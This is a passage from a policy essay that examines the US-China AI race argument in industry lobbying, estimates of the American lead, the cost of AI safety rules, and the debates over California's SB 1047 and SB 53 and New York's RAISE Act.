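Export controls were also on both lists, but companies disagreed about those among themselves.

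### What the plan granted

OpenAI proposed that companies could volunteer to share information about their models with the Commerce Department and, in return, get protection from liability, including from state rules on the security of frontier models. Binding state laws would thus give way to a voluntary federal arrangement. Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could override state laws, so the White House's AI Action Plan could not have granted this request in full. The plan did tell agencies to limit funding where a state's AI rules might make the money less effective, but it also said that Washington should not interfere with "prudent laws" that don't unduly restrict innovation.

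OpenAI's most extreme claim about China concerned copyright. It said that if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American companies lost fair use, the legal doctrine that permits some copying without permission, then "the race for AI is effectively over". But a company without fair use can still buy licenses, as OpenAI had already done with several publishers, so much of the disadvantage is the price of those licenses. If they cost the industry $10 billion a year, that would be about 1.5 percent of the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend on AI in 2026. Google's objection that negotiations with owners are long and unpredictable is more serious, because a company can't buy a license from an owner it can't find. Even so, neither the price of licenses nor the difficulty of negotiating them would end a race by itself.

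OpenAI's requests were rather modest, given that claim. It wanted the government to promote American copyright principles abroad, check whether companies had enough data, open up more government data, and take the industry's side in important disputes. The plan granted part of the request for government data, with measures to give researchers better access to federal data and to make federally funded researchers disclose some of their datasets. It left out fair use, an omission Georgetown Law calls "a surprising snub" to the AI industry.

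AI companies cited China in their requests, but the written plan did not grant all of them. President Trump did use the argument about China in his speech introducing the plan. According to TheWrap's *Trump Says It Is 'Not Do-able' for AI Companies to Pay*, he said that companies couldn't pay for every article they used and added, "China's not doing it." The speech didn't change the law, and fair use remained a question for the courts. One possible reason the plan left out copyright is that copyright owners can lobby too. Just Security lists the News/Media Alliance, a publishers' group, among those who sent comments on the plan.

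The industry did best on data centers. OpenAI had suggested new exemptions from the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to review the environmental effects of projects they approve, and the plan proposed them. But the administration was already moving in this direction. Trump had declared an energy emergency on his first day in office and set up a National Energy Dominance Council in February, a month before either company's submission. OpenAI opened its letter with a quotation from one of Trump's executive orders and described several of its financing ideas as solutions the administration had already proposed. In those cases, the White House may have influenced OpenAI.

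OpenAI had also complained that federal employees were largely unable to use AI, and Scale AI had claimed that the US government was behind China's in using it. The plan directed agencies to give frontier language models to all employees whose work could benefit, and called for the military to adopt AI "aggressively". These measures were valuable to companies that sell AI to the government, including Google, which had not made the argument about China. In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon awarded OpenAI and Google contracts worth up to $200 million each.

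Many others had asked for similar things. The White House (2025) published more than 10,000 comments on the plan. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) found several themes that companies shared, including preemption, permissive copyright rules and more infrastructure. A close match between the plan and one company's submission is therefore not enough to credit the plan's contents to that submission.

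The companies may not have needed a persuasive argument. Two of the three officials who signed the plan's introduction had close ties to the industry. Michael Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale, and David Sacks was an investor in Palantir, Meta and Amazon, among others. Jacob Helberg, whose claim that China was racing towards AGI appeared in Reuters in 2024, has advised Palantir's chief executive. These officials could have agreed with the companies before reading any comments. Their ties to the industry are evidence of corporate influence, but also a reason to doubt that the race narrative produced it.

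Donations are weaker evidence. Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, even though some of them wanted opposite policies on chip exports. Together they provided about 2.5 percent of the $239 million the fund raised.

### Loans, guarantees and tax credits

In its March submission, OpenAI had also asked for public money. It supported a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund), tax credits, loans, and government guarantees and purchases that would show investors there was demand for American AI. The plan's infrastructure chapter included none of these for data centers, and its discussion of chip factories included a promise not to make "bad deals for the American taxpayer".

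OpenAI (2025) wrote to the White House science office again in October, this time about electricity. It called electricity "a strategic asset" that underpins the American advantage in AI. By its figures, the United States added 51 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while China added 429. The company proposed extending a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers and the equipment in them.

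The comparison with China is a better argument here than it was for copyright, because data centers need power and China builds power plants much faster. But it supports building power plants and transmission lines, which would also serve households and other industries. A tax credit for data centers would not help a company that already had the money and was waiting for a grid connection.

In November OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said at a conference that a federal "backstop" could make it cheaper to borrow for AI infrastructure. After an outcry, she said OpenAI was not seeking one, and Altman wrote that the company did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers. These denials are hard to reconcile with the request in the March submission, though that request was for the industry in general.

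David Sacks responded by ruling out a federal bailout for AI, saying that the country had at least five major developers of frontier models and that if one failed, others would take its place. This is a good answer to any company that presents its own survival as necessary for beating China. The United States can win the race even if that company fails, and a guarantee for it might hold back a better one. Sacks had used the race to argue for deregulation, but he evidently didn't think it justified this kind of subsidy.

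### From benefit to motive

None of this shows what the speakers believed. Critics often infer that a company promotes the race narrative because it would benefit, but this reveals little about the company's motives, since almost any request can be made to fit. If Scale had asked only for fewer rules, a critic could say that it wanted to avoid costs. Scale also asked for testing standards, and the critic can say that it wanted to sell tests.

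Comparing OpenAI with Google is more informative. Both wanted to train on copyrighted work and to get relief from state laws, and that shared interest is enough to explain their requests. OpenAI's argument about China explains only how it presented them, and the quotations from Trump and Vance in its letter suggest that it had its audience in mind. OpenAI may still have believed the argument, since people often choose, from several arguments they believe, the one their audience will like best. Google may have judged its audience differently or had more business to protect abroad.

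A message that changes with the speaker's interests is better evidence of opportunism. Zuckerberg's shift between 2016 and 2018 looks like this, but Facebook had by then spent years failing to get back into the Chinese market, which might have changed his opinion as well as his interests. Using the same argument for unrelated requests is another sign. The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, invoked China against antitrust bills before it invoked China against AI rules. Responsible Statecraft puts Meta's spending on the group at more than $85 million and describes the spending as a campaign against AI regulation, but some of that money paid for the earlier campaign against the antitrust bills.

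Altman's 2017 pitch is even better evidence, because in it he made a specific factual claim that he apparently could not support. If the officials' account is right, he was at least careless about whether the claim was true, and someone who asks for billions of dollars based on a rumor deserves less trust the next time.

Officials can often avoid the question of motive by asking companies for figures on how much a request would help the United States compete with China. Faster grid connections would probably help American developers whatever their reasons for wanting them. The case for free use of copyrighted work depends on the cost of licenses, which a company could disclose.

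### A funder of hawks and of their critics

Profit also can't explain all of the hawkish policy of the Biden years, because some of the people who wanted to slow China down had started out worried about the technology itself. The Cairo Review describes how an early concern that anyone might misuse advanced AI turned, around 2021 and 2022, into a concern that China's government in particular might misuse it or reach AGI first.

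Open Philanthropy, a foundation focused on global catastrophic risks and funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, supported several of the institutions involved. It funded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank where some of the officials behind the chip controls had worked, and RAND, whose draft Amodei credited for his "entente strategy". It also paid for the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies.

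A foundation that wants to prevent catastrophes could support chip controls in good faith, because the controls might keep dangerous systems out of an authoritarian government's hands or give safety researchers more time. Cooperation advocates can reply that the policy is provocative whatever its supporters' motives. The controls are the American action that most clearly changed Chinese policy, so people who wanted to make AI safer may have done more to intensify the competition than any company's advertising.

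Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, also had some ties to the industry. It once gave OpenAI $30 million, and its former chief executive joined Anthropic's staff in 2025. Transformer, which reports all this, discloses that the foundation is its primary funder and also supports the center where Lu works as a journalist.

The same foundation has funded think tanks that helped make the case for containing China and Transformer, a publication that calls the case overstated and names the foundation among those who shaped it. A reader who thinks funding determines opinions therefore has reason to suspect the critics too, but the foundation's interests can't explain both messages. Transformer may have been gentler on its funder than an outsider would be, but most of its evidence is testimony, submissions and contracts that people with other funders can check.

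## Whether safety rules would cost the United States its lead

Even if China would race whatever Americans said, it doesn't follow that the United States should leave its AI companies unregulated. American drugmakers have foreign rivals too, and hardly anyone concludes that they should sell untested drugs. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the extra step the "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. It is the view that a month of additional speed is worth more to national security than any risk that oversight would remove in the near term. Abiri argues that this view needs three premises:

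1. A burst of speed produces a lead that rivals cannot quickly erase.
2. Safety rules slow development enough to matter.
3. Getting ahead this way adds more to security than hasty, lightly governed deployment takes away.

He thinks all three are false. The second is certainly weak for modest rules about testing and disclosure. The other two are harder to judge, because they depend on how much of China's progress comes from copying American work.

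### How long the lead is

Abiri's figures on the gap between American and Chinese models end in February 2025. Most newer estimates measure the lead in time. The table includes Raschka's index and *Open-weight models*, a series of comparisons by the research group Epoch AI. Two estimates come from government testers, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The last estimate is Dan Wang's own judgment, from the Hoover Institution's *America and China*.

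| Comparison | Date | American lead | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, best open-weight model | December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| General ability, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | About 6 months | CAISI |
| Hacking, best open-weight model | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking, two leading open-weight models | July 2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Overall judgment of the leading labs | November 2026 | 6–9 months | Hoover Institution |

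Kimi K3 shows how much the lead varies from one skill to another. When Moonshot unveiled it in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten top American models at building the visible parts of websites. A week later, British and American government testers found it far behind at hacking (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. The testers also gave it 41 known flaws in software that the Chrome browser uses. It never managed to use one to run code of its choice on the target, while the best American models did so with 20 of the flaws on average.

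Raschka's 93-day figure also depends on the date it is measured, because the gap grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. The gap was 64 days on November 4, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. But Moonshot had been selling access to the model since October 23, as Willison noted at the time, and the gap on that day was 52 days by the same count.

Abiri concludes from the short gap that advantages in AI "evaporate in months". Individual advances do, but the overall lead has held up fairly well. Epoch AI put the average gap between open and closed models at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The gap persisted because American labs kept making new advances while Chinese labs matched the old ones. The argument for deregulation therefore depends on a lead of a few months being worth having and on safety rules shrinking it, not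 on any single advance lasting.

### How know-how leaks

Arbel and Tokson think the lead is short because knowledge about AI is "leaky". Sometimes the leader publishes it, as Google did in 2017 with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI then used the transformer to overtake Google. Rivals can also copy a model by distillation, training their own model on its outputs. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models for this purpose.

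Even releasing a product can reveal information to rivals. Arbel and Tokson think DeepSeek could match OpenAI's o1 so quickly because o1's release showed that models got much better by reasoning for longer before answering, even though OpenAI revealed little about its methods. They conclude that a leader who speeds up may speed up its rivals too.

They acknowledge two technologies in which leads have lasted for decades: stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest features on advanced chips. Both require huge investments, specialized factories and skills that engineers learn on the job, none of which a rival can download. Algorithms spread much more easily. But AI also runs on chips, many of which are made with those lithography machines, so part of the American lead is similarly durable. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less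 than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Wang puts total American computing capacity at roughly seven times China's.

The United States' large advantage in chips produces a lead of only a few months, partly because the chips are split among many American companies, while the quality of a frontier model depends on how many a single project can use. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* put Google's share of the world's advanced compute at about 15 percent and OpenAI's at 5 to 10 percent. China could narrow the gap by pooling its smaller supply, though it has shown little sign of doing so.

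The United States may also be able to slow the transfer of AI capabilities to China. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, the American lead should grow when American companies make distillation harder. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reports that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind. Neither measure requires the government to give up safety rules.

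The best argument for a lasting lead is that AI could improve itself. Suppose AI systems make research ten times faster, and an American lab reaches this point three months before a Chinese one. In those three months, the American lab makes as much progress as it would have made in 30 months at the old pace. If research keeps accelerating, the gap in ability between their systems keeps widening, even though the Chinese lab is never more than three months behind.

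Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improving AI would keep accelerating, because returns on research usually diminish and shortages of chips and electricity would hold back even a very clever AI. If progress levels off, the Chinese lab catches up soon after its own systems start to improve themselves. This is the most important uncertainty about the first premise, and evidence from present models doesn't settle it. But anyone who expects runaway self-improvement also has an unusually strong reason to test the first system carefully, since its flaws might carry over into everything it designs.

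### What safety rules cost

Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives the most concrete estimate of the cost. He considers rules that would require the biggest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help someone attack infrastructure or make biological weapons. Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already run similar tests, and he puts their yearly budgets at $5 million and $15 million. He allows $25 million for a large company to do the work itself.

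Alexander expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion to train, so the tests would add about 0.1 percent to that cost. People who work at AI labs told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a total of about 1 percent. He added perhaps another 1 percent for what safety advocates might ask for next, such as outside audits and a way to verify where chips are.

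He then compares this with the American advantage in compute, which he put at tenfold. If training costs 2 percent more, an American company can train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best, instead of 10 times. He also equates that advantage with a lead of one to two years. If each doubling of compute adds the same amount of time to the lead, a 2 percent increase in training costs shortens it by three to six days.

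Other policies would affect the American lead far more than safety rules would. Alexander cites a projection that selling China advanced chips could cut the American advantage to about two times. A drop from ten times to two would shorten the lead by between 8 and 17 months. Immigration may matter too. According to The Next Web (2026), the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, with most of the fall in the last year.

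Some of Alexander's numbers are doubtful. The same tests would add 5 percent to the costs of a company that spends $500 million on training rather than $25 billion. He also seems to overestimate how much time a compute advantage gains, since a seven- to tenfold advantage has coincided with a measured lead of well under a year. But correcting for this strengthens his argument, because if a tenfold advantage is worth only six months, a 2 percent cost would shorten the lead by less than two days.

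The bigger problem is that he measures the burden mainly in money. Waiting three weeks for a test result delays even a company with plenty of cash.

Abiri goes further and argues that good rules can speed companies up, but his examples are mixed. Britain's financial regulator lets some companies test new products under supervision, and those that completed the trials attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but the regulator may have admitted the more promising companies. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress let the regulator charge companies fees to pay for reviews. This is good evidence that a well-funded regulator works faster. But 9.9 months is longer than any of the table's estimates of the American lead, so an approval process as slow as the one for drugs could use up the whole lead.

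### An illustration with a three-month lead

How much a safety rule would reduce the US lead depends on what the rule delays. Suppose the United States is three months ahead and requires three weeks of testing before a company releases a model. The public release would be delayed by about a quarter of the lead. But the company's researchers could keep using the model and training its successor during testing, so internal research need not slow down. The delay also wouldn't accumulate, so the tenth model tested this way would still come out only three weeks late.

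Suppose a different rule slows all research by 5 percent, perhaps because researchers need permission for each large experiment. The United States would lose 1.2 months, or 40 percent of its lead, over two years, and the entire three months over five years. This second rule does more damage in a race to AGI, though it may sound milder. The first matters more in a contest for customers, because they can't buy a model that is still in testing.

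Both calculations assume that Chinese labs make all their progress independently. If they learned everything from American releases, a three-week delay would hold them back by three weeks too, and slower American research would slow them just as much. If half their progress came from American work, the 5 percent rule would shrink the American lead by about 0.6 months over two years instead of 1.2. So the more someone believes that China copies American models, the less they should worry that safety rules will shrink the lead.

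### The best case for deregulation

Deregulators have a good point about conflicting state rules. Arbel and Tokson quote a technology lobbyist who warned that "a fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down". If ten states each required their own three-week test, one after another, a model would wait about seven months, compared with three weeks if all ten accepted the same test. This supports a common standard more than it supports having no rules, but Congress may take years to agree on one.

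Vague rules can also do harm that is hard to measure in days. Alexander favors safety rules but criticizes a 2024 Colorado law that would make organizations check the AI they use for "algorithmic discrimination", a term he considers poorly defined. A very large company can pay lawyers to work out what the law means, while a small business might decide not to use AI at all. Alexander also thinks China's best chance of winning is to use AI in factories, schools and weapons. If he is right, rules that discourage ordinary users could help China more than rules for the biggest developers would.

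Small firms often suffer most from regulation, even when legislators target large ones. Abiri concedes that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis to curb risk-taking on Wall Street, increased banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. Ninety percent of small banks reported higher compliance costs, and many dropped some mortgages and lines of credit. The safety bills that Alexander discusses avoid much of this problem because their main duties fall on the biggest AI companies.

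The deregulators' remaining argument is that the lead is now so short that weeks matter. A three-week test would have used up 40 percent of the 52-day lead that the United States had when Moonshot began selling Kimi K3.1 Pro. On the index that Willison cites, the Chinese model scored 55, while the best American model scored 58 and cost twice as much. An American company that released its next model three weeks late might well have lost customers.

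This is weaker as an argument about national security. The shorter the lead, the sooner China has whatever the United States gains by hurrying. A few weeks matter a great deal only if something decisive can happen in that time, such as runaway self-improvement by AI systems. Some hawks expect that, but several officials who want deregulation do not.

### What China requires of its own companies

China's binding rules on generative AI had been in force for almost a year and a half when David Sacks complained in January 2025 that China would not hold back its companies as President Biden's order had held back American ones. Companies that offer generative AI to the public have to file details of their algorithms, pass a security assessment and uphold "core socialist values". According to Abiri, Baidu delayed its ERNIE Bot chatbot for about six months while regulators finished their assessment.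 The process later got faster, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. Chinese labs continued to catch up with American ones under these rules, though they might have done so faster without them.

Deregulators can fairly reply that many of these rules protect the Communist Party more than the public. Chinese regulators were also worried enough about speed to drop a draft requirement that every service get a license in advance. Because the rules apply to public products, labs can do research without waiting for approval. The rules are like the three-week test in the illustration, which delays a release without slowing the work behind it.

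Some Chinese companies have also accepted delays or limits for the sake of safety. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (Abdullahi) reports that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model while it completed safety work. Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). If developers in both countries wait three weeks, the gap between them stays the same. But American officials can't count on Chinese companies to keep accepting delays or limits voluntarily.

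### Whether speed makes the country safer

A lead does have some value for security. AISI describes the gap in hacking ability between the best closed models and open-weight models as preparation time, during which defenders can use the closed models before attackers can download something as good. The gap was mostly 6 to 10 months in 2025 and had shrunk to between 4 and 7 months by July 2026. This time matters because developers can't monitor an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

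Whether deregulation would give defenders more time again depends on whether Chinese labs copy American models. Suppose looser rules let American labs reach each new level of ability a month sooner. If Chinese labs work independently, defenders gain an extra month before Chinese models reach the same level. If Chinese labs copy, their models also improve a month sooner, so defenders have the same interval between the American and Chinese models as before, and everyone has a month less to prepare for the new abilities. A testing period before release could help defenders if developers let them use the model during the test and rivals can't copy it until it comes out.

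Abiri argues that deregulation removes the best defenses against the threats that worry its supporters. He mentions labels that show where a video came from, and screening by companies that make DNA to order, which could stop someone from buying the parts of a dangerous virus. These measures are sensible, but they have little bearing on whether to slow down AI developers. A DNA company can screen its orders whichever country's model designed the sequence, and a government could require this without slowing AI labs. American rules on testing models would also do little to stop a terrorist who had downloaded a Chinese one.

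The case for testing is stronger for the most advanced American models. As long as the United States is ahead, new dangerous abilities will usually appear first in American labs, where Chinese rules don't apply. If American rules don't apply either, the public has to rely on the companies' own judgment.

Safety rules might also lengthen the lead. Alexander points out that California's 2025 safety law makes large developers report how they protect unreleased models from theft. Suppose a set of rules delays American labs by six days, the upper end of the range that follows from his figures, and a theft would wipe out a 93-day lead. The rules would lengthen the lead on average if they made such a theft about 7 percentage points less likely. He adds that a disaster could lead to a panic like the one after the September 11 attacks, and to much harsher rules than the ones companies now oppose.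 He thinks modest rules would probably be worth a 1 percent increase in the cost of training if they halved the chance of this.

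## The China argument against California's SB 1047 and later state laws

The first big American fight over rules of this kind was about SB 1047, a California bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It applied to developers of models that cost at least $100 million to train. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, explain that the bill would have required these developers to publish and follow a written safety plan and take "reasonable care" not to cause or enable catastrophes such as biological attacks. Developers would also have had to pay for a yearly outside audit and be able to shut down any model still in their control. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to predict whether a customer meant to train such a model.

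The bill passed the Assembly 49 to 15 and the Senate 29 to 9, according to Astral Codex Ten. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. The opponents' letters and the governor's reasons are public, so the fight is a useful test of the charge that the race narrative serves companies that want light regulation.

### What the opponents wrote about China

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which also ran the campaign website stopsb1047.com, sent Wiener a 14-page letter, and OpenAI (2024) sent him a shorter one. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, also sent him a letter, which House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published. She and seven other California Democrats then asked Newsom for a veto, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill*, and Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) later wrote to the speaker of the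 Assembly. Newsom also heard from two technology associations, SIIA and CTA (2024), from a group of eight organizations that included NetChoice (2024), and from a coalition of 14 led by the California Chamber of Commerce (2024).

| Letter | References to China or other rivals | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz, August 2 | Two passages, neither among its seven listed objections | Start-ups, liability, vague terms, open source |
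| House Science Committee Democrats (Lofgren), August 7 | None, though it mentions "U.S. competitiveness" | Immature science, open source, California's economy |
| Eight House Democrats, August 15 | None in Roll Call's account | Immature science, open source, California's economy |
| Lofgren and Eshoo, August 19 | A short paragraph on China near the end | Weak evidence, open source, small firms |
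| OpenAI, August 21 | One mention of China | Need for federal rules, loss of talent |
| SIIA and CTA, August 30 | "Less safe foreign models", with no country named | Liability, lack of safety standards |
| NetChoice and others, August | None; the foreign example to avoid is Europe | Hypothetical harms, compliance costs |
| California Chamber of Commerce and others, September 6 | Unnamed "other countries" that could dominate AI | Liability, open source, state revenue |

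Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, called SB 1047 "well-intentioned but ill-informed", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024). Longterm Wiki's *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047* summarizes her concerns as innovation and regulatory overreach. An *Open Letter* to Governor Newsom with 228 signers was about open source, investment and small businesses. China came up when one signer, the head of a start-up, added a comment asking whether the governor would rather see China or America win.

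Most opponents either left China out or used it as a supporting point. Counting mentions of China may slightly understate its role, since readers in 2024 would have thought of China first when they saw "other countries". But far more of the letters' text is about other subjects.

Andreessen Horowitz came closest to a full argument about China. It wrote that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up", citing a New York Times article from the previous week, and that this made it "the worst time" to burden American developers. In a later section on California's economy, it warned that developers might leave for other states and countries, including China. But its examples of companies that had moved or expanded elsewhere were Apple, HP and Tesla, which had gone to North Carolina and Texas. A developer's move to Texas would hurt California but not the United States' position in a race with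 China. A developer who moved to China would have to pass a government security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public.

OpenAI cited China in arguing that the federal government, rather than the states, should set AI safety rules. It wrote that a federal framework would help the United States keep its advantage over "countries like China", and that federal agencies knew more than California's about biological and nuclear threats. This argument works only if the federal government adopts such rules. OpenAI pointed to President Biden's executive order on AI and to several bills in Congress. Five months later President Trump revoked the order, and David Sacks cited China in defending the decision.

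The most plausible version of the argument was the warning by SIIA and CTA about foreign models. If American companies had stopped releasing open-weight models for fear of lawsuits, users might well have downloaded Chinese ones instead. By December 2026 the best open-weight model was Chinese even though SB 1047 had been vetoed, but the law might have made that happen sooner.

### The objections that took up the space

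The open-source objection was more concrete. The bill could have held a developer responsible for harm that someone else caused with a modified copy of its model. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, told Roll Call that this was like telling people never to produce raw materials that someone might use to make something dangerous. Lofgren added that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off at any time. Supporters replied that amendments had dealt with most of these objections, and that the shutdown rule applied only to models the developer still controlled. Andreessen Horowitz disputed that reading of the bill.

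Its letter also argued that the $100 million threshold would not protect start-ups for long, because some already raised more than that to train their models and the computing power used for training was growing about fourfold each year. It objected to the penalties, which in that version of the bill were 10 percent of the cost of the computing power for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model at the threshold, that would be $10 million and then $30 million.

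Identifiable people made these objections. Jeffrey Quesnelle, the founder of the start-up Nous Research, wrote under the open letter that his company had begun moving its offices out of California because of the bill. No one could name a Chinese lab that would overtake an American one because of the bill. The Markup's (2024) August report on the industry's case mentioned open source and start-ups in its heading.

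### Wiener's answer

Wiener answered OpenAI on the day of its letter, saying that it did not criticize a single provision of the bill. This was nearly right, since the letter's only specific complaint was that state officials would enforce the bill. Payment Expert (2024) reported that Wiener agreed Congress would ideally regulate AI but doubted it ever would. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that sponsored the bill, criticized Congress more harshly. In *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to Pelosi and the eight House members, Gandhi found it surprising that people "mired in gridlock" on federal rules would obstruct a state that was trying to write some.

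On national security, Wiener cited two former defense officials who supported the bill. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, had run the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, so his opinion about whether the bill would weaken the country deserves some weight. Andrew Weber had been the assistant secretary of defense responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defense, which qualified him to judge the dangers the bill addressed, but not particularly its effect on competition with China. Two endorsements can't show that the bill would have done the United States no harm, but they make it harder to claim that national security was a reason only to oppose it.

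Wiener's better reply was that the bill asked the labs to formalize safety evaluations they had already publicly promised to perform, according to the summary in Longterm Wiki's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*. If a company was going to run the tests anyway, the law could slow it down only through what it added, such as audits, paperwork and caution about lawsuits. A company that said the tests themselves would make it lose to China would be admitting that it had not meant to keep its promise.

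Wiener also said that the bill covered any company doing business in California, so a developer could not avoid it by leaving the state. Andreessen Horowitz argued that the text contained no such condition. If Wiener was right, a Chinese company selling access to a very large model in California would have had the same duties as OpenAI, though the state would have had trouble enforcing them in Beijing.

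OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed SB 1047, while Elon Musk's xAI supported it, as did Anthropic after some amendments. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, wants to deny China advanced chips, so his company's support shows that people who worry a great deal about China can still accept such a law.

### Newsom's reasons

Newsom's veto message does not mention China. His main objection was that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. He warned that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and mentioned the risk of curtailing innovation.

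He also disagreed with people who thought California had no role in regulating AI's national security implications, and wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did not act. He thereby rejected OpenAI's main argument, the one that mentioned China.

Newsom's official reasons for the veto may not have been his real ones. Astral Codex Ten, relying on anonymous supporters of the bill, argues that he can't have meant what he wrote, because nobody wanted tougher rules for small models. Newsom's critics on both sides had indeed worried about regulating small developers too much. But three weeks before the veto, the Chamber of Commerce had complained that the bill was "too narrow" as well as too broad, since cheaper models could also cause critical harms. The Chamber wanted to kill the bill, not widen it, and Newsom may have borrowed its objection for the same purpose.

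The objection also looked stronger after December 2024, when DeepSeek released its V3 model and put the cost of the final training run at under $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but V3 still suggested that a $100 million threshold might miss some very capable models, including Chinese ones. An opponent could have built a serious argument about China on the point that the law would bind American developers of expensive models and miss foreign developers of cheap ones, but the letters of 2024 contain only hints of it.

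Supporters of the bill said Newsom vetoed it because he owed favors to investors who opposed it, above all Ron Conway, who gave $200,000 to the 2021 campaign against recalling Newsom. They were guessing about his motives and had just lost, but even they did not suggest that he was thinking about China.

### How much the argument can have mattered

The China argument probably made little difference to the veto. Without it, opponents would still have told Newsom that the bill would discourage open-source releases, cover start-ups and drive companies out of the state. The Chamber of Commerce warned that lost tax revenue could run to tens of millions of dollars in an already difficult budget year, and a governor is more responsible for the state's budget than for the balance of power with China. Newsom also already partly agreed with the opponents. Earlier in 2024, in a Berkeley speech that the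 Chamber quoted to him, he had said that over-regulating AI could put California in "a perilous position".

Legislators were not much persuaded by the argument either. Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI, and Lofgren and Eshoo had all raised the China argument by August 21, but both houses still passed the bill at the end of the month.

The argument may have had more influence on the members of Congress, whose work is national policy. Lofgren and Eshoo concluded that the bill would be "adverse to the national interest", and wrote in the next paragraph that the American lead over China was "by no means guaranteed". Their unusual intervention in state politics made a veto somewhat easier for a Democratic governor to justify. But Lofgren had already argued against the bill on August 7 without mentioning China, so China was at most an additional reason for her.

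Companies seem to have adjusted the argument to the audience. OpenAI mentioned China once in an August 2024 letter to a California senator, and more than 30 times, by Transformer's count, when it wrote to the Trump White House seven months later. Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers stop talking about regulation once he brings up China, but he thanked Newsom for siding with "California Dynamism, economic growth, and freedom to compute".

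### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend something better. One of the group's leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor whose article attacking SB 1047 had featured prominently in the congressional letter and Pelosi's statement. In its report, the group called for more openness about safety practices, reporting of dangerous incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on these recommendations, as Encode (2025) and other supporters pointed out when they wrote to Newsom in September 2025.

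SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. It left out SB 1047's shutdown requirement, mandatory audits and duty of reasonable care, which had attracted most of the complaints about open source and liability. Its main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it was hard to present as a threat to start-ups.

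OpenAI used the China argument again in a 2025 letter to Newsom, urging consistent federal guidelines as the best way to "maintain America's edge over the PRC" (People's Republic of China). Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly one year after he vetoed SB 1047.

After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, Chinese labs were a more obvious threat than they had been in 2024. If fear of China had been behind Newsom's veto of SB 1047, he should have found it harder to sign a safety law in 2025. But the law he signed, SB 53, was much milder, so the comparison can't show what he would have done with SB 1047 a year later. He most likely changed his mind because SB 53 answered the objections about start-ups and open source, and because it was based on a report he had commissioned.

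China featured much more heavily in the campaign against New York's RAISE Act, which the state legislature passed in June 2025. The act requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Its sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, was running for Congress when a super PAC backed by Andreessen Horowitz targeted him. According to TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*, the group's leaders said that such laws would "open the door for China to win the global race for AI leadership". The firm's letter against SB 1047 had emphasized China less, but it was addressed to a state senator, while the super PAC's statement was part of a national election campaign.

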